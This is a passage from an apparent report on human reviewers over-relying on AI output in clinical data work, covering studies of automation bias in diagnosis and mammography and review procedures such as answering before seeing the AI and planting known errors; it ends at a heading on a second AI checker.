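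Each of these layers depends at some point on a person noticing a mistake while reading code or a list of differences. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from general software development. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) summarises this evidence, though it mainly proposes a new way of organising code review. It cites a finding that AI-written changes need more rounds of review than human-written ones, which could mean that the code is worse or that reviewers are more careful with it.

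They also cite research in which reviewers with AI assistance found more minor issues but no greater number of serious defects. Kamalı and colleagues suggest that automated support may draw attention to the easier problems. If this also happens in clinical programming, an AI assistant might help a reviewer correct a dozen column labels but miss that the program wrongly takes the baseline from visit 2. Developers can also rely too much on AI output, though this problem is not limited to code.

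People can do much better under favourable conditions. Kamalı and colleagues recount that formal inspections at IBM in the 1970s found up to 80% of errors before testing began, leaving at least one in five undetected at that stage. Small teams inspected human-written code, using assigned roles, written checklists and a trained moderator.

These results apply only partly to clinical programming. Software reviewers usually examine a small change to a program that already works, often with a set of tests that the change has to pass. A statistical programmer may have to review a whole new program, and whether it is right depends on an analysis plan that isn't in the code. The clinical reviewer also has advantages, including real data to run the program on and, for important results, a second program to compare it with. The software findings therefore can't provide a detection rate for clinical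 code, but they are a reason to doubt that a long list of review comments means the reviewer has found the serious errors.

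## How reviewers come to over-rely on AI output

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that the reviewer's own check should have rejected. Its main source is automation bias, people's tendency to favour automated output over contrary information. For example, a coder relies on the software too much if they know that "Orthostatic hypotension" requires a blood-pressure reading but approve the term without one because the software proposed it. Reviewers also miss errors for other reasons. A coder may not know about the blood-pressure requirement, which training can teach, and a programmer who misses a baseline taken from the wrong visit may simply be bad at spotting that kind of mistake.

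Approving that term is a commission error, in which the reviewer follows wrong advice. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem that the system did not flag. For example, a data manager might overlook a row that records dizziness as starting three weeks before the first tablet, because the AI highlighted other rows but not that one.

### Measuring over-reliance

Companies can easily count how often reviewers accept AI output, but a high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are over-relying on it. In the earlier example, 300 of 10,000 adverse events were coded wrongly. An excellent coder who rejects exactly those 300 accepts 97% of the output. A careless coder who rejects 300 at random also accepts 97%, but catches only about 9 of the errors.

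It is better to count only the wrong outputs that reviewers accept, but people make many of the same mistakes without AI. If coders accept 40 of 100 wrong terms, the AI may have misled them on all 40. Or they might have chosen the same wrong term for 30 of those events with nothing on the screen but the patient's words. The measure therefore needs a comparison:

over-reliance = share of wrong outputs accepted − share of the same items on which the same people make the same error unaided.

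In this example, it is 40% − 30%, or 10 percentage points. Researchers can get the unaided figure by having people judge the same items with and without AI, several weeks apart, or by randomly assigning items to the two conditions.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 voice consultations with virtual patients in spring 2025. An assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the physicians saw them in only 140, chosen at random. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and visible, physicians put the same diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was wrong and hidden, they did so in 19 of 47 (40%). Because physicians often made the same error without seeing the suggestion, the 57% can't all be attributed to the assistant.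 The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37, so the true effect of seeing the suggestion could be large or absent.

The published counts also show that when the assistant's suggestion was right, physicians agreed with it in 82% of consultations if they could see it and 64% if they couldn't. Showing a suggestion therefore raised agreement with it by 17 or 18 points, whether it was right or wrong. The counts are small and unadjusted, but they suggest that the physicians weren't good at telling the assistant's right suggestions from its wrong ones.

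Over-reliance can look harmless when it is measured as a share of all cases rather than of the cases where the AI was wrong. Those 29 consultations are 57% of those with a wrong suggestion on screen but only 21% of all 140. In the coding example, a coder who approves every term without reading it follows wrong advice on only 3% of all events.

### Following wrong advice

One cause of commission errors is anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first answer they see. Suppose a hospital note says that a patient's dizziness began "a couple of weeks after starting the tablets", which she did on 10 March. A reviewer with only the note would enter 24 March as an estimate. If the AI proposes 14 March, the reviewer might settle on 19 March. Researchers express this pull as the weight of advice:

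weight = (final answer − unaided answer) ÷ (AI's answer − unaided answer).

The weight here is (19 − 24) ÷ (14 − 24), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the reviewer fully adopted its answer.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring and automation bias separately. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 pieces of tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier one. Such strong influence is not necessarily a mistake, since averaging two independent estimates often reduces error, and the experts were more accurate overall with AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway towards independent, well-intentioned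 advice is generally rational, although people typically move only about 30% of the way.

The researchers measured automation bias by counting the times an expert had answered correctly alone but switched to a wrong answer after inaccurate AI advice. The rate was about 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The AI may not have caused all of these switches, because a person who makes the same difficult estimate twice will sometimes be right only the first time. A second round without AI would have shown how often this happens.

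Anchoring works differently in medical coding, because a coder can't enter the average of two MedDRA terms. It probably changes the question the coder asks. With an empty field, the coder has to think about which term best fits "dizzy on getting up". If the field already contains "Orthostatic hypotension", which looks acceptable at a glance, the coder may ask only whether that term is acceptable.

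Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured commission errors in a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion | Overall accuracy on the 40 (calculated) |
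|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column assumes that the figures for right suggestions hold for the 28 mammograms in the main set that had a right suggestion. Since 70% of the suggestions in that set were right, the two less experienced groups would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. They accepted too many wrong suggestions, but they also rejected about a fifth of the right ones, so telling them to be more sceptical might not have helped.

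We can't tell how much of the inexperienced group's 60-point gap came from over-reliance, because the radiologists never rated the mammograms unaided. If the group would have scored 60% without suggestions, for instance, right suggestions raised its score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. Still, such a large gap is hard to explain unless the suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists.

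Dratsch and colleagues began with correct suggestions because people may come to trust a tool as they see it work. Health Imaging quotes their concern that radiologists who trust an AI system may "stop critically engaging with the AI results". A coder could easily do the same. If a coding tool is 99% accurate and its errors are randomly scattered, more than a third of batches of 100 terms will contain no errors. Several clean batches are evidence that the tool is good, so checking less after them is partly reasonable. But 500 correct codes for headache and nausea are weak evidence of how well the tool will code "giddy in the mornings".

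There is less evidence for this cause than one might expect. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment all saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how those suggestions affected them. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study that varied the order of correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions, and the order did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones. However, an experiment can hardly reproduce the months of mostly correct output that a data reviewer sees.

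Fluent wording may also lead reviewers to accept wrong output. A language model can justify a wrong term with a sentence such as "symptoms on standing are consistent with a postural fall in blood pressure". The sentence is medically sensible, but it doesn't mention that nobody took a reading. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, note that language models present false medical content fluently and express high confidence whether or not they are right. Reviewers therefore don't see the usual signs of a careless draft, such as hesitation or clumsy phrasing. But *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes the warnings about premature acceptance to viewpoint and survey papers. To test the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give reviewers the same wrong answer in polished and in clumsy wording.

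### Missing what the system did not flag

Eye-tracking offers some insight into omission errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, published in July 2026. Ten readers judged mammograms without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The 60 cases analysed included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had wrongly flagged.

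On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. With AI, they also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these images (0.44 instead of 0.47), and each fixation was a little shorter. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, apparently describes the same experiment and gives the readers' median experience as 14 years. Experience gave some protection from wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment, but perhaps it gives less when there is no suggestion to disagree with.

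The readers' errors on the normal mammograms show why the unaided comparison matters.

| Items on which the AI was wrong | Reviewers wrong with AI | Reviewers wrong unaided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed (Nottingham) | 61% | 29% | +32 points |
| Normal mammograms the AI flagged (Nottingham) | 61% | 79% | −18 points |
| Consultations with a wrong main suggestion (Madrid) | 57% | 40% | +17 points, uncertain |

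With AI, readers were wrong on 61% of the mammograms where it had missed a cancer and 61% of those it had wrongly flagged. Their error rate on the missed cancers was much higher than without AI. But the wrongly flagged mammograms were hard to read anyway, and readers did better on them with AI than without. The scores the system attached to its marks may even have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it, although the AI had marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. All readers worked unaided first, so practice or a changed threshold for recalling patients could explain some of the differences.

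Looking less at unflagged areas doesn't always lower overall accuracy. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports on a 2025 eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI were more accurate, and spent more time on the flagged areas and less on the rest of the breast. According to *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, the study used 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. If the AI flags most of the cancers, the gain from spending more time on flagged areas can exceed the loss elsewhere. The Nottingham team chose many cases on which the AI was wrong, which made the loss visible.

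Omission errors are also more likely when true problems are rare. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, on the tendency to miss more true cases as they become less common. The higher an AI system's recall, the rarer errors become among the values it leaves unflagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 trial values, one in 50 was wrong overall, but only one in 244 (40 of 9,742) was wrong among those the AI left unflagged. A reviewer who reads 60 unflagged values an hour would come across an error about once every four hours, and it's hard to stay alert for something that rare.

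Wolfe also warns against expecting much from removing cases the AI considers clean. If 0.4% of women in a screening programme have cancer, removing half of the women without cancer raises the rate among the rest to only about 0.8%. The same arithmetic applies when a data manager skips the half of the unflagged values that look safest. Even if the other half contains all 40 errors, only one in 122 of its values is wrong.

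### Time pressure and loss of skill

Before a trial's results can be analysed, the sponsor locks the database so that nobody can change it. A data manager with 400 AI-drafted queries to approve on the last evening before the lock has less time to open each patient's record, and can approve each query with one click.

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by limiting the time for half of the images. Under this limit, experts didn't switch from right to wrong answers more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. The AI's estimate also influenced them more. Relying on it more was partly sensible, because time pressure had made their unaided estimates worse and AI reduced that harm. Earlier studies outside pathology disagree on whether people rely on automation more or less under time pressure.

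AI may add to the pressure on reviewers if managers assume it saves time. In the Madrid simulation, consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. In the Nottingham experiment, median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. A manager who shortens the review schedule because the AI does the drafting could therefore leave reviewers with less time than they need to check its work.

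Loss of skill takes longer. A coder who approves proposed terms for three years gets little practice in searching the dictionary. Liu and colleagues distinguish this deskilling from "never-skilling", in which beginners who start with AI don't acquire the skill. Never-skilling may be the greater worry for data management departments, because today's experienced coders learned without AI, but their successors may not.

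The most direct evidence is from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites a study of doctors looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI after it became routine. The study compared the two periods without randomization, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further research.

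Loss of skill can also make the measure defined above understate over-reliance. Suppose that when a company introduces an AI system, its coders accept 40% of the system's wrong terms and would make 10% of the same errors unaided. Over-reliance is then 30 percentage points. Three years later, they still accept 40%, but their skills have declined and they would make 30% of the errors unaided. Measured over-reliance has dropped to 10 points, although the coders catch no more of the system's errors than before. To detect this, the company needs a record of how well its coders performed before the system arrived, or a comparison group that codes without it.

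### Physicians and wrong advice from language models

Most of the older experiments used systems that mark images or give short answers. Language models give physicians lists of diagnoses with reasons, which are more like the query texts and coding rationales that data reviewers see.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They answered first unaided, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's ChatGPT-o1, and again after seeing the model's reasoning. Physicians who didn't specialise in blood diseases improved significantly, while the specialists, who started from a higher level, did not. When the right diagnosis wasn't among the ten, answers usually stayed the same or got worse. The odds of this were about 46 times as high as when the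 list contained the right diagnosis, but the confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is highly uncertain. Seeing the model's reasoning didn't help.

Much of this apparently strong evidence of over-reliance may reflect only a lost benefit, because Yu and colleagues put unchanged answers in the same category as worse ones. A physician who sensibly ignored a useless list counts the same as one who gave up a good answer because of it. The physicians rated the misleading output as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone noticed the problem in time.

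Other experiments suggest that wrong advice can do harm. Liu and colleagues describe a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below the unaided level. Correct recommendations reportedly raised the probability of a correct decision tenfold, though this must refer to odds unless unaided accuracy was below 10%. Sánchez cites a trial in which a language model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

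*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a 2026 randomized experiment in which 20 radiology residents judged written cases of possible breast cancer. Residents with more training were far less susceptible to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). Such a large effect from 20 people needs confirmation, but Dratsch's results are consistent with it. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced and more self-assured pathologists relied less on the AI, but that those who felt surer of their answers while using it relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in an approved item is therefore poor evidence that the item is right.

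### When experts catch the mistakes

The best contrary evidence is a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026). Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two assessed each patient, and one of them, chosen at random, had help from AMIE, an experimental system based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Specialists then judged the assessments without knowing which were assisted. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones, and missing content in 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

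AMIE sometimes hallucinated. In one case, it reported a heart muscle abnormality that wasn't in the scan report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists mostly catch them, but the published counts come from the cardiologists' own reports, so they leave out any hallucination that a cardiologist believed. The trial provides stronger evidence that whatever the cardiologists missed didn't outweigh the benefit of AMIE's help.

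The cardiologists may also have underestimated what AMIE left out. They reported omissions by AMIE in about 7 of the 107 cases, but the specialists found missing content in about 19 of the assisted assessments. The cardiologists may have left out some of that content even though AMIE's report included it, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the difference is consistent with people noticing invented findings more easily than missing ones.

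People can also be more sceptical of AI than of one another. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied second readers, who check the first reader's judgement of a mammogram. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. For a company where one coder already checks another's work, the relevant baseline may be how often the checker accepts a colleague's mistakes.

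Experts sometimes rely on AI too little. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The main difference between the good and bad results is probably how easily the expert could check the AI's answer. A cardiologist who doubts an invented finding can look for it in the scan report. Physicians in the Madrid simulation had no laboratory results or scans to check the suggested diagnosis against, and the Nottingham readers had no mark prompting them to look again at a missed cancer. Liu and colleagues also report that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The cardiologists also knew that after each case they would have to state whether AMIE had invented or omitted anything, which may have prompted them to check for such errors.

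The expert's own ability matters too, because wrong advice can only mislead someone who would otherwise have been right. In the Madrid simulation, AI raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest. This contrast is exaggerated because the researchers defined difficulty by the unaided physicians' results in the same study, so cases those physicians got right by luck count as easy. Even so, easy items need more than a quick glance. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a pathology study with a different pattern, in which an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

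### How far this applies to clinical data review

All of these experiments tested health professionals who were making diagnoses, reading images or judging risk. None tested data managers, medical coders or record abstractors at their usual work, so any estimate of over-reliance in those jobs has to be extrapolated from these clinical tasks. Similarly, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers (who perform ultrasound scans), bases its warnings about automation bias on evidence from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology because no comparable experiment had tested sonographers during live scanning.

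The Octozi experiment is the nearest evidence from data work, but it can't show whether reviewers over-relied on the AI. The detection system would have missed only about 3 of the discrepant entries that reviewers saw with AI, too few to show whether reviewers overlooked the entries it didn't flag. The comparison with unaided review is useless for measuring commission errors, because reviewers working in the spreadsheet flagged most of the clean entries.

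The most obvious difference between the experiments and real data review is the AI's error rate. The AI was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms in the main part of Dratsch's experiment (30%), in 98 of 260 consultations in Madrid (38%) and on 28 of 60 cases in Nottingham (47%). A coding tool in daily use might be wrong on 3% of terms. Participants who see a bad suggestion every few minutes have a chance to become suspicious, whereas a coder may work for an hour without seeing one, so the experiments probably understate over-reliance in this respect.

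Other differences suggest that studies of diagnosis overstate how much data reviewers over-rely on AI output. Much of what a data reviewer checks is easier to verify than a diagnosis. For example, the patient's words appear beside the proposed MedDRA term, and the reviewer can compare a start date with the date of the first tablet. Programmed checks also catch some errors that the reviewer misses. Checks that require opening another document, such as consulting the analysis plan to confirm the baseline visit, are more like the diagnostic tasks. An adverse event that the AI failed to extract from a hospital note is like a missed cancer, because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

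The size of the effect in data work therefore remains unknown, and measuring it under normal conditions would take a lot of reviewing. If 1% of outputs are wrong, reviewers have to check about 10,000 to encounter 100 errors. If they accepted 40% of those errors, that rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and measuring how reviewers do without AI would take a similar amount of work. Researchers can save time by planting more errors, but reviewers may then become more alert than usual.

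## Review procedures meant to reduce over-reliance

A company can change how its reviewers work without knowing exactly how much they over-rely on AI. For example, it can hide the AI's proposed MedDRA term until the coder has chosen one, or plant known errors and count how many the coder catches. Most of the evidence on such procedures comes from other fields, including teaching, radiology and law.

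A good procedure makes reviewers reject more of the wrong output without rejecting much more of the right output. When the AI is usually right, rejecting even a small share of its correct output can offset most of the benefit. Suppose a tool codes 9,700 of 10,000 adverse events correctly. If a procedure leads coders to fix a third of the 300 wrong terms but also to change 1 in 100 of the correct terms to wrong ones, it removes 100 errors and adds 97.

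### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The software shows the coder the patient's words, such as "dizzy on getting up", and an empty field. The AI's proposal appears only after the coder has entered a term, and the coder then keeps or changes the entry. A coder who chose "Dizziness postural" and then sees "Orthostatic hypotension" has a reason to look for a blood-pressure reading.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this order on trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The 218 participants in the main analysis read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the 12 recommendations were deliberately wrong.

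| Final answers | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after a wrong recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the wrong recommendation completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after a right recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI's recommendation was wrong, participants who answered before seeing it did about as well as those without AI, while those who saw it first did worse. When the recommendation was right, the order made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval running from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 3.

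If answering first gains 16 points on wrong output and loses one point on right output, it raises overall accuracy only when more than about 6% of the output is wrong. The one-point loss may be due to chance, and that uncertainty matters for a tool that is usually right, so a company would have to measure both effects on its own data.

A trial with physicians found no clear advantage in answering before seeing the AI's output. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points against it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's output first scored significantly higher, by 8.9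 points. But the AI alone scored higher than either group, so the trial provides little evidence on whether answering first protects against bad advice.

The expert's answer can also influence the AI's. Physicians who gave their answers first then pasted them into the conversation. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI hadn't seen the physician's answers. The AI's instructions were to analyse the case independently. The prompt in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) lets clinicians hold back their reasoning until the model has finished its analysis. In medical coding, the software can generate the AI's term without sending the AI the coder's term.

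The main drawback is that the expert does the whole task on every item, which removes much of the time saving. In Everett's trial, cases took 57 seconds longer when physicians answered first, though the difference wasn't significant. The difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the procedure. A company might therefore reserve this procedure for serious adverse events. The stored first answers would also show how often coders err unaided, which the company needs to know to measure over-reliance.

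The procedure fails if a busy coder types "Dizziness" every time just to reveal the AI's term. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, also cites work in which steps meant to force people to think made automation bias worse.

### Showing the source passage beside the value

When AI extracts a value from a document, the software can display the passage it came from. A reviewer confirming that dizziness began on 18 March then reads one sentence of a hospital letter instead of searching ten pages.

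The most relevant experiment comes from legal rather than clinical work. A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond to a claim, but it has to check that the claimant's documents meet certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students each reviewed 12 debt-collection cases, with or without recommendations from a system built on GPT-4.1. The model picked out quotations from the case file, and ordinary software discarded any it couldn't find in the original. The model then wrote a recommendation that cited the remaining quotations.

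Accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant, and students spent 26% less time on the average requirement. On the five requirements where the time saving was statistically significant, it ranged from 24% to 34%. Accuracy rose most on requirements that involved searching several pages for facts, such as the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt (from 86% to 95%). Assisted students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong answers where unaided students answered correctly.

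Worledge and colleagues had no group that saw recommendations without quotations, so their experiment can't isolate the quotations' effect. They cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues that comes closer to doing so, in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting of passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

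An accurate quotation can still support the wrong value. For example, a hospital letter might include "dizziness since 18 February" about an earlier episode on a different drug, then give 18 March as the start of the present dizziness two pages later. If the AI proposes 18 February and quotes the letter word for word, software can confirm that the quotation is in the letter and the reviewer can see that the dates match, but the date belongs to the wrong episode. Showing the whole paragraph and every other mention of dizziness would help, but would give the reviewer more to read. Even then, source passages can't reveal an adverse event that the AI failed to extract.

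### Explanations

A coding tool can also give reasons for its choice, and their format seems to affect how people use them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

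| Format | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% | 75% |
| List of five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% | 65% (first on the list) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% | 80% |

The ranges in the third column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare answer, so the reasoning doesn't appear to have protected them, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped radiologists identify GPT-4's mistakes. GPT-4 also got one more case right when it wrote out its reasoning. On the cases where the format didn't affect whether GPT-4 was right, radiologists scored 94% with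 the reasoning and 96% with the list, so the reasoning no longer had an advantage over the list. GPT-4 on its own did better than every group of radiologists.

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses most often when shown the list of five, though each format had only four to seven wrong answers, and the formats weren't all wrong on the same cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list discourages people from considering anything outside it. A coding tool that offers five MedDRA terms might have the same effect, even though it seems to leave the choice to the coder.

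Worledge and colleagues draw on an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations help only when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task. For example, an explanation might be that the baseline comes from visit 3 because the patient took her first tablet on 10 March, just after that day's reading. A programmer can check that by looking up the date and two times. But if the AI reports that a patient's notes mention no other adverse events, an explanation doesn't make this easier to check. The reviewer has to either read the notes, which is the whole task, or trust the AI.

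This may be why explanations often make over-reliance worse. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong recommendations. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* attributes such results to superficial engagement, and describes an alternative in which people see the explanation without the recommendation. A coding tool could display "dizzy only on standing; no blood-pressure reading" and let the coder choose the term. The coder would have to think about the facts, but could still choose the wrong term if the AI had left out an important fact.

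Explanations take time to read. GPT-4's step-by-step output averaged 189 words per case, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. A reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need about 130 hours to read output of the longer length for 10,000 coded events.

### Independent review by two people

Two reviewers can judge the same output without seeing each other's decisions, and a third person can settle the differences. Like double programming, this works only to the extent that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors and each reviewer catches 70. If their misses are independent, about 9 errors will get past both. But if the output is persuasive and the same 20 errors fool both reviewers, 20 will get through.

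There is little direct evidence on how many AI errors a second reviewer would catch. The nearest comes from the default-judgment experiment, in which research assistants set the reference standard. On the hardest requirement, the date of the last payment, assistants working independently agreed 88% of the time. If they all made mistakes equally often and independently of one another, each was wrong on about 6% of cases, and a majority of three would be wrong on about 1%. The majority would be wrong more often if some cases confused everyone.

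High agreement can be misleading. Annotators agreed 92% of the time on the requirement about the balance of the debt, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most cases met this requirement, so two people who approved nearly everything would often have agreed without reading carefully. Reviewers of AI output that is usually right can agree often for the same reason.

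Each annotator spent an average of 14 minutes on a case, so three needed about 42 minutes, compared with the roughly four minutes that court attorneys have. A company that can't afford double review of everything could limit it to a few critical fields. Showing the AI's output to only one reviewer can make the two more independent, although the other then has to do the full task.

### Seeded errors with feedback

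A quality manager can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by replacing some correct outputs in a batch with wrong ones. Reviewers know that the batch may contain planted errors, but not where they are. The manager then counts how many the reviewer caught and corrected. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes a similar measure for research on AI use, the rate at which people override planted errors.

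Suppose the manager plants 50 errors and the coder catches and repairs 38. The estimated detection rate is 38 ÷ 50, or 76%. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is 0.76, *n* is 50 and *z* is 1.96. This gives a range from 63% to 86%. The coder may therefore miss anywhere from one error in seven to more than one in three. Narrowing the margin to about five points either way would take roughly 280 planted errors.

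Feedback is most useful when it shows what kinds of error the coder missed. Suppose 10 of the 50 planted terms added a clinical finding that nobody had reported, and the coder missed 8 of those but only 4 of the other 40. A coder who is told this knows to look for unsupported findings. Coders seldom get such feedback in ordinary work, and no trial seems to have tested whether it makes data reviewers more accurate.

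Planted errors have to resemble the AI's real errors, or the measured detection rate will be misleading. Suppose the same coder also finds 60 real errors in the batch. If the detection rate for real errors is also 76%, the batch contained about 79 and about 19 remain. But if the planted errors were easier to spot and the coder caught only half of the real ones, the batch contained 120 and 60 remain. For a patient who reported dizziness, "Fractured leg" is an obvious error, so a manager who plants it will learn very little about whether the coder would catch a plausible wrong code such as "Orthostatic hypotension".

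A company can reuse the AI's past mistakes, but it knows only about the ones someone caught, which were probably easier to spot than average. A careful recheck of a random sample can find harder ones. The company can also invent plausible errors. For Yan's experiment, GPT-4 drafted the wrong recommendations, and Yan revised them so that each contained one central error. Seven experts then rated how plausible they looked, and the items kept averaged 4.3 out of 5. Yan rewrote texts that were too implausible, or whose length or tone gave them away. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) describes a test on financial documents for which five experts screened errors written by a language model and limited the number in each document.

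Someone must remove every planted error before anyone uses the data. In the example, the coder missed 12, which would otherwise stay in the trial data as wrong terms. The 38 repaired items also need checking, because the coder may have chosen an acceptable term that differs from the original. The safest method is to plant errors in a copy of the review queue, keep a list that reviewers can't see, and restore the original values from that list. The manager also has to stop queries about planted errors from reaching hospitals, where a nurse could waste time on them or change a correct value. Engineers must also keep planted items out of the AI's training data.

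Preparing and reviewing realistic planted errors takes expert time. The procedure can also fail if reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors and look for those instead of real ones, or if so many are planted that reviewers become unusually alert.

### Training and rotation

Training can teach reviewers what the AI gets wrong, ideally with examples from their own work. A coder might practise on 30 terms proposed by the AI, including several that add an unreported finding, and discuss the mistakes with an experienced colleague. The training takes a few hours and needs to be repeated when the AI changes.

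The evidence suggests that training alone isn't enough. The law students in the default-judgment experiment had an 80-minute session with practice on acceptable and unacceptable cases, and still accepted some wrong recommendations. Everett and colleagues reminded physicians that the AI could be wrong, yet in 8% of the cases where physicians answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after they consulted it. Neither study had a comparison group without the training or reminder, so these measures may have helped somewhat.

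Rotation means changing what reviewers do, so that they don't approve the same kind of output for months. A coder might spend one day a fortnight coding without AI, which would maintain skills and give an up-to-date measure of unaided accuracy, or two coders could exchange trials. These are sensible precautions against habit and loss of skill, but they have no direct experimental support in data review. Exchanging trials can also do harm, because a coder who has worked on a cancer trial for a year may recognise an odd term that a newcomer would accept.

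### A second AI model as checker

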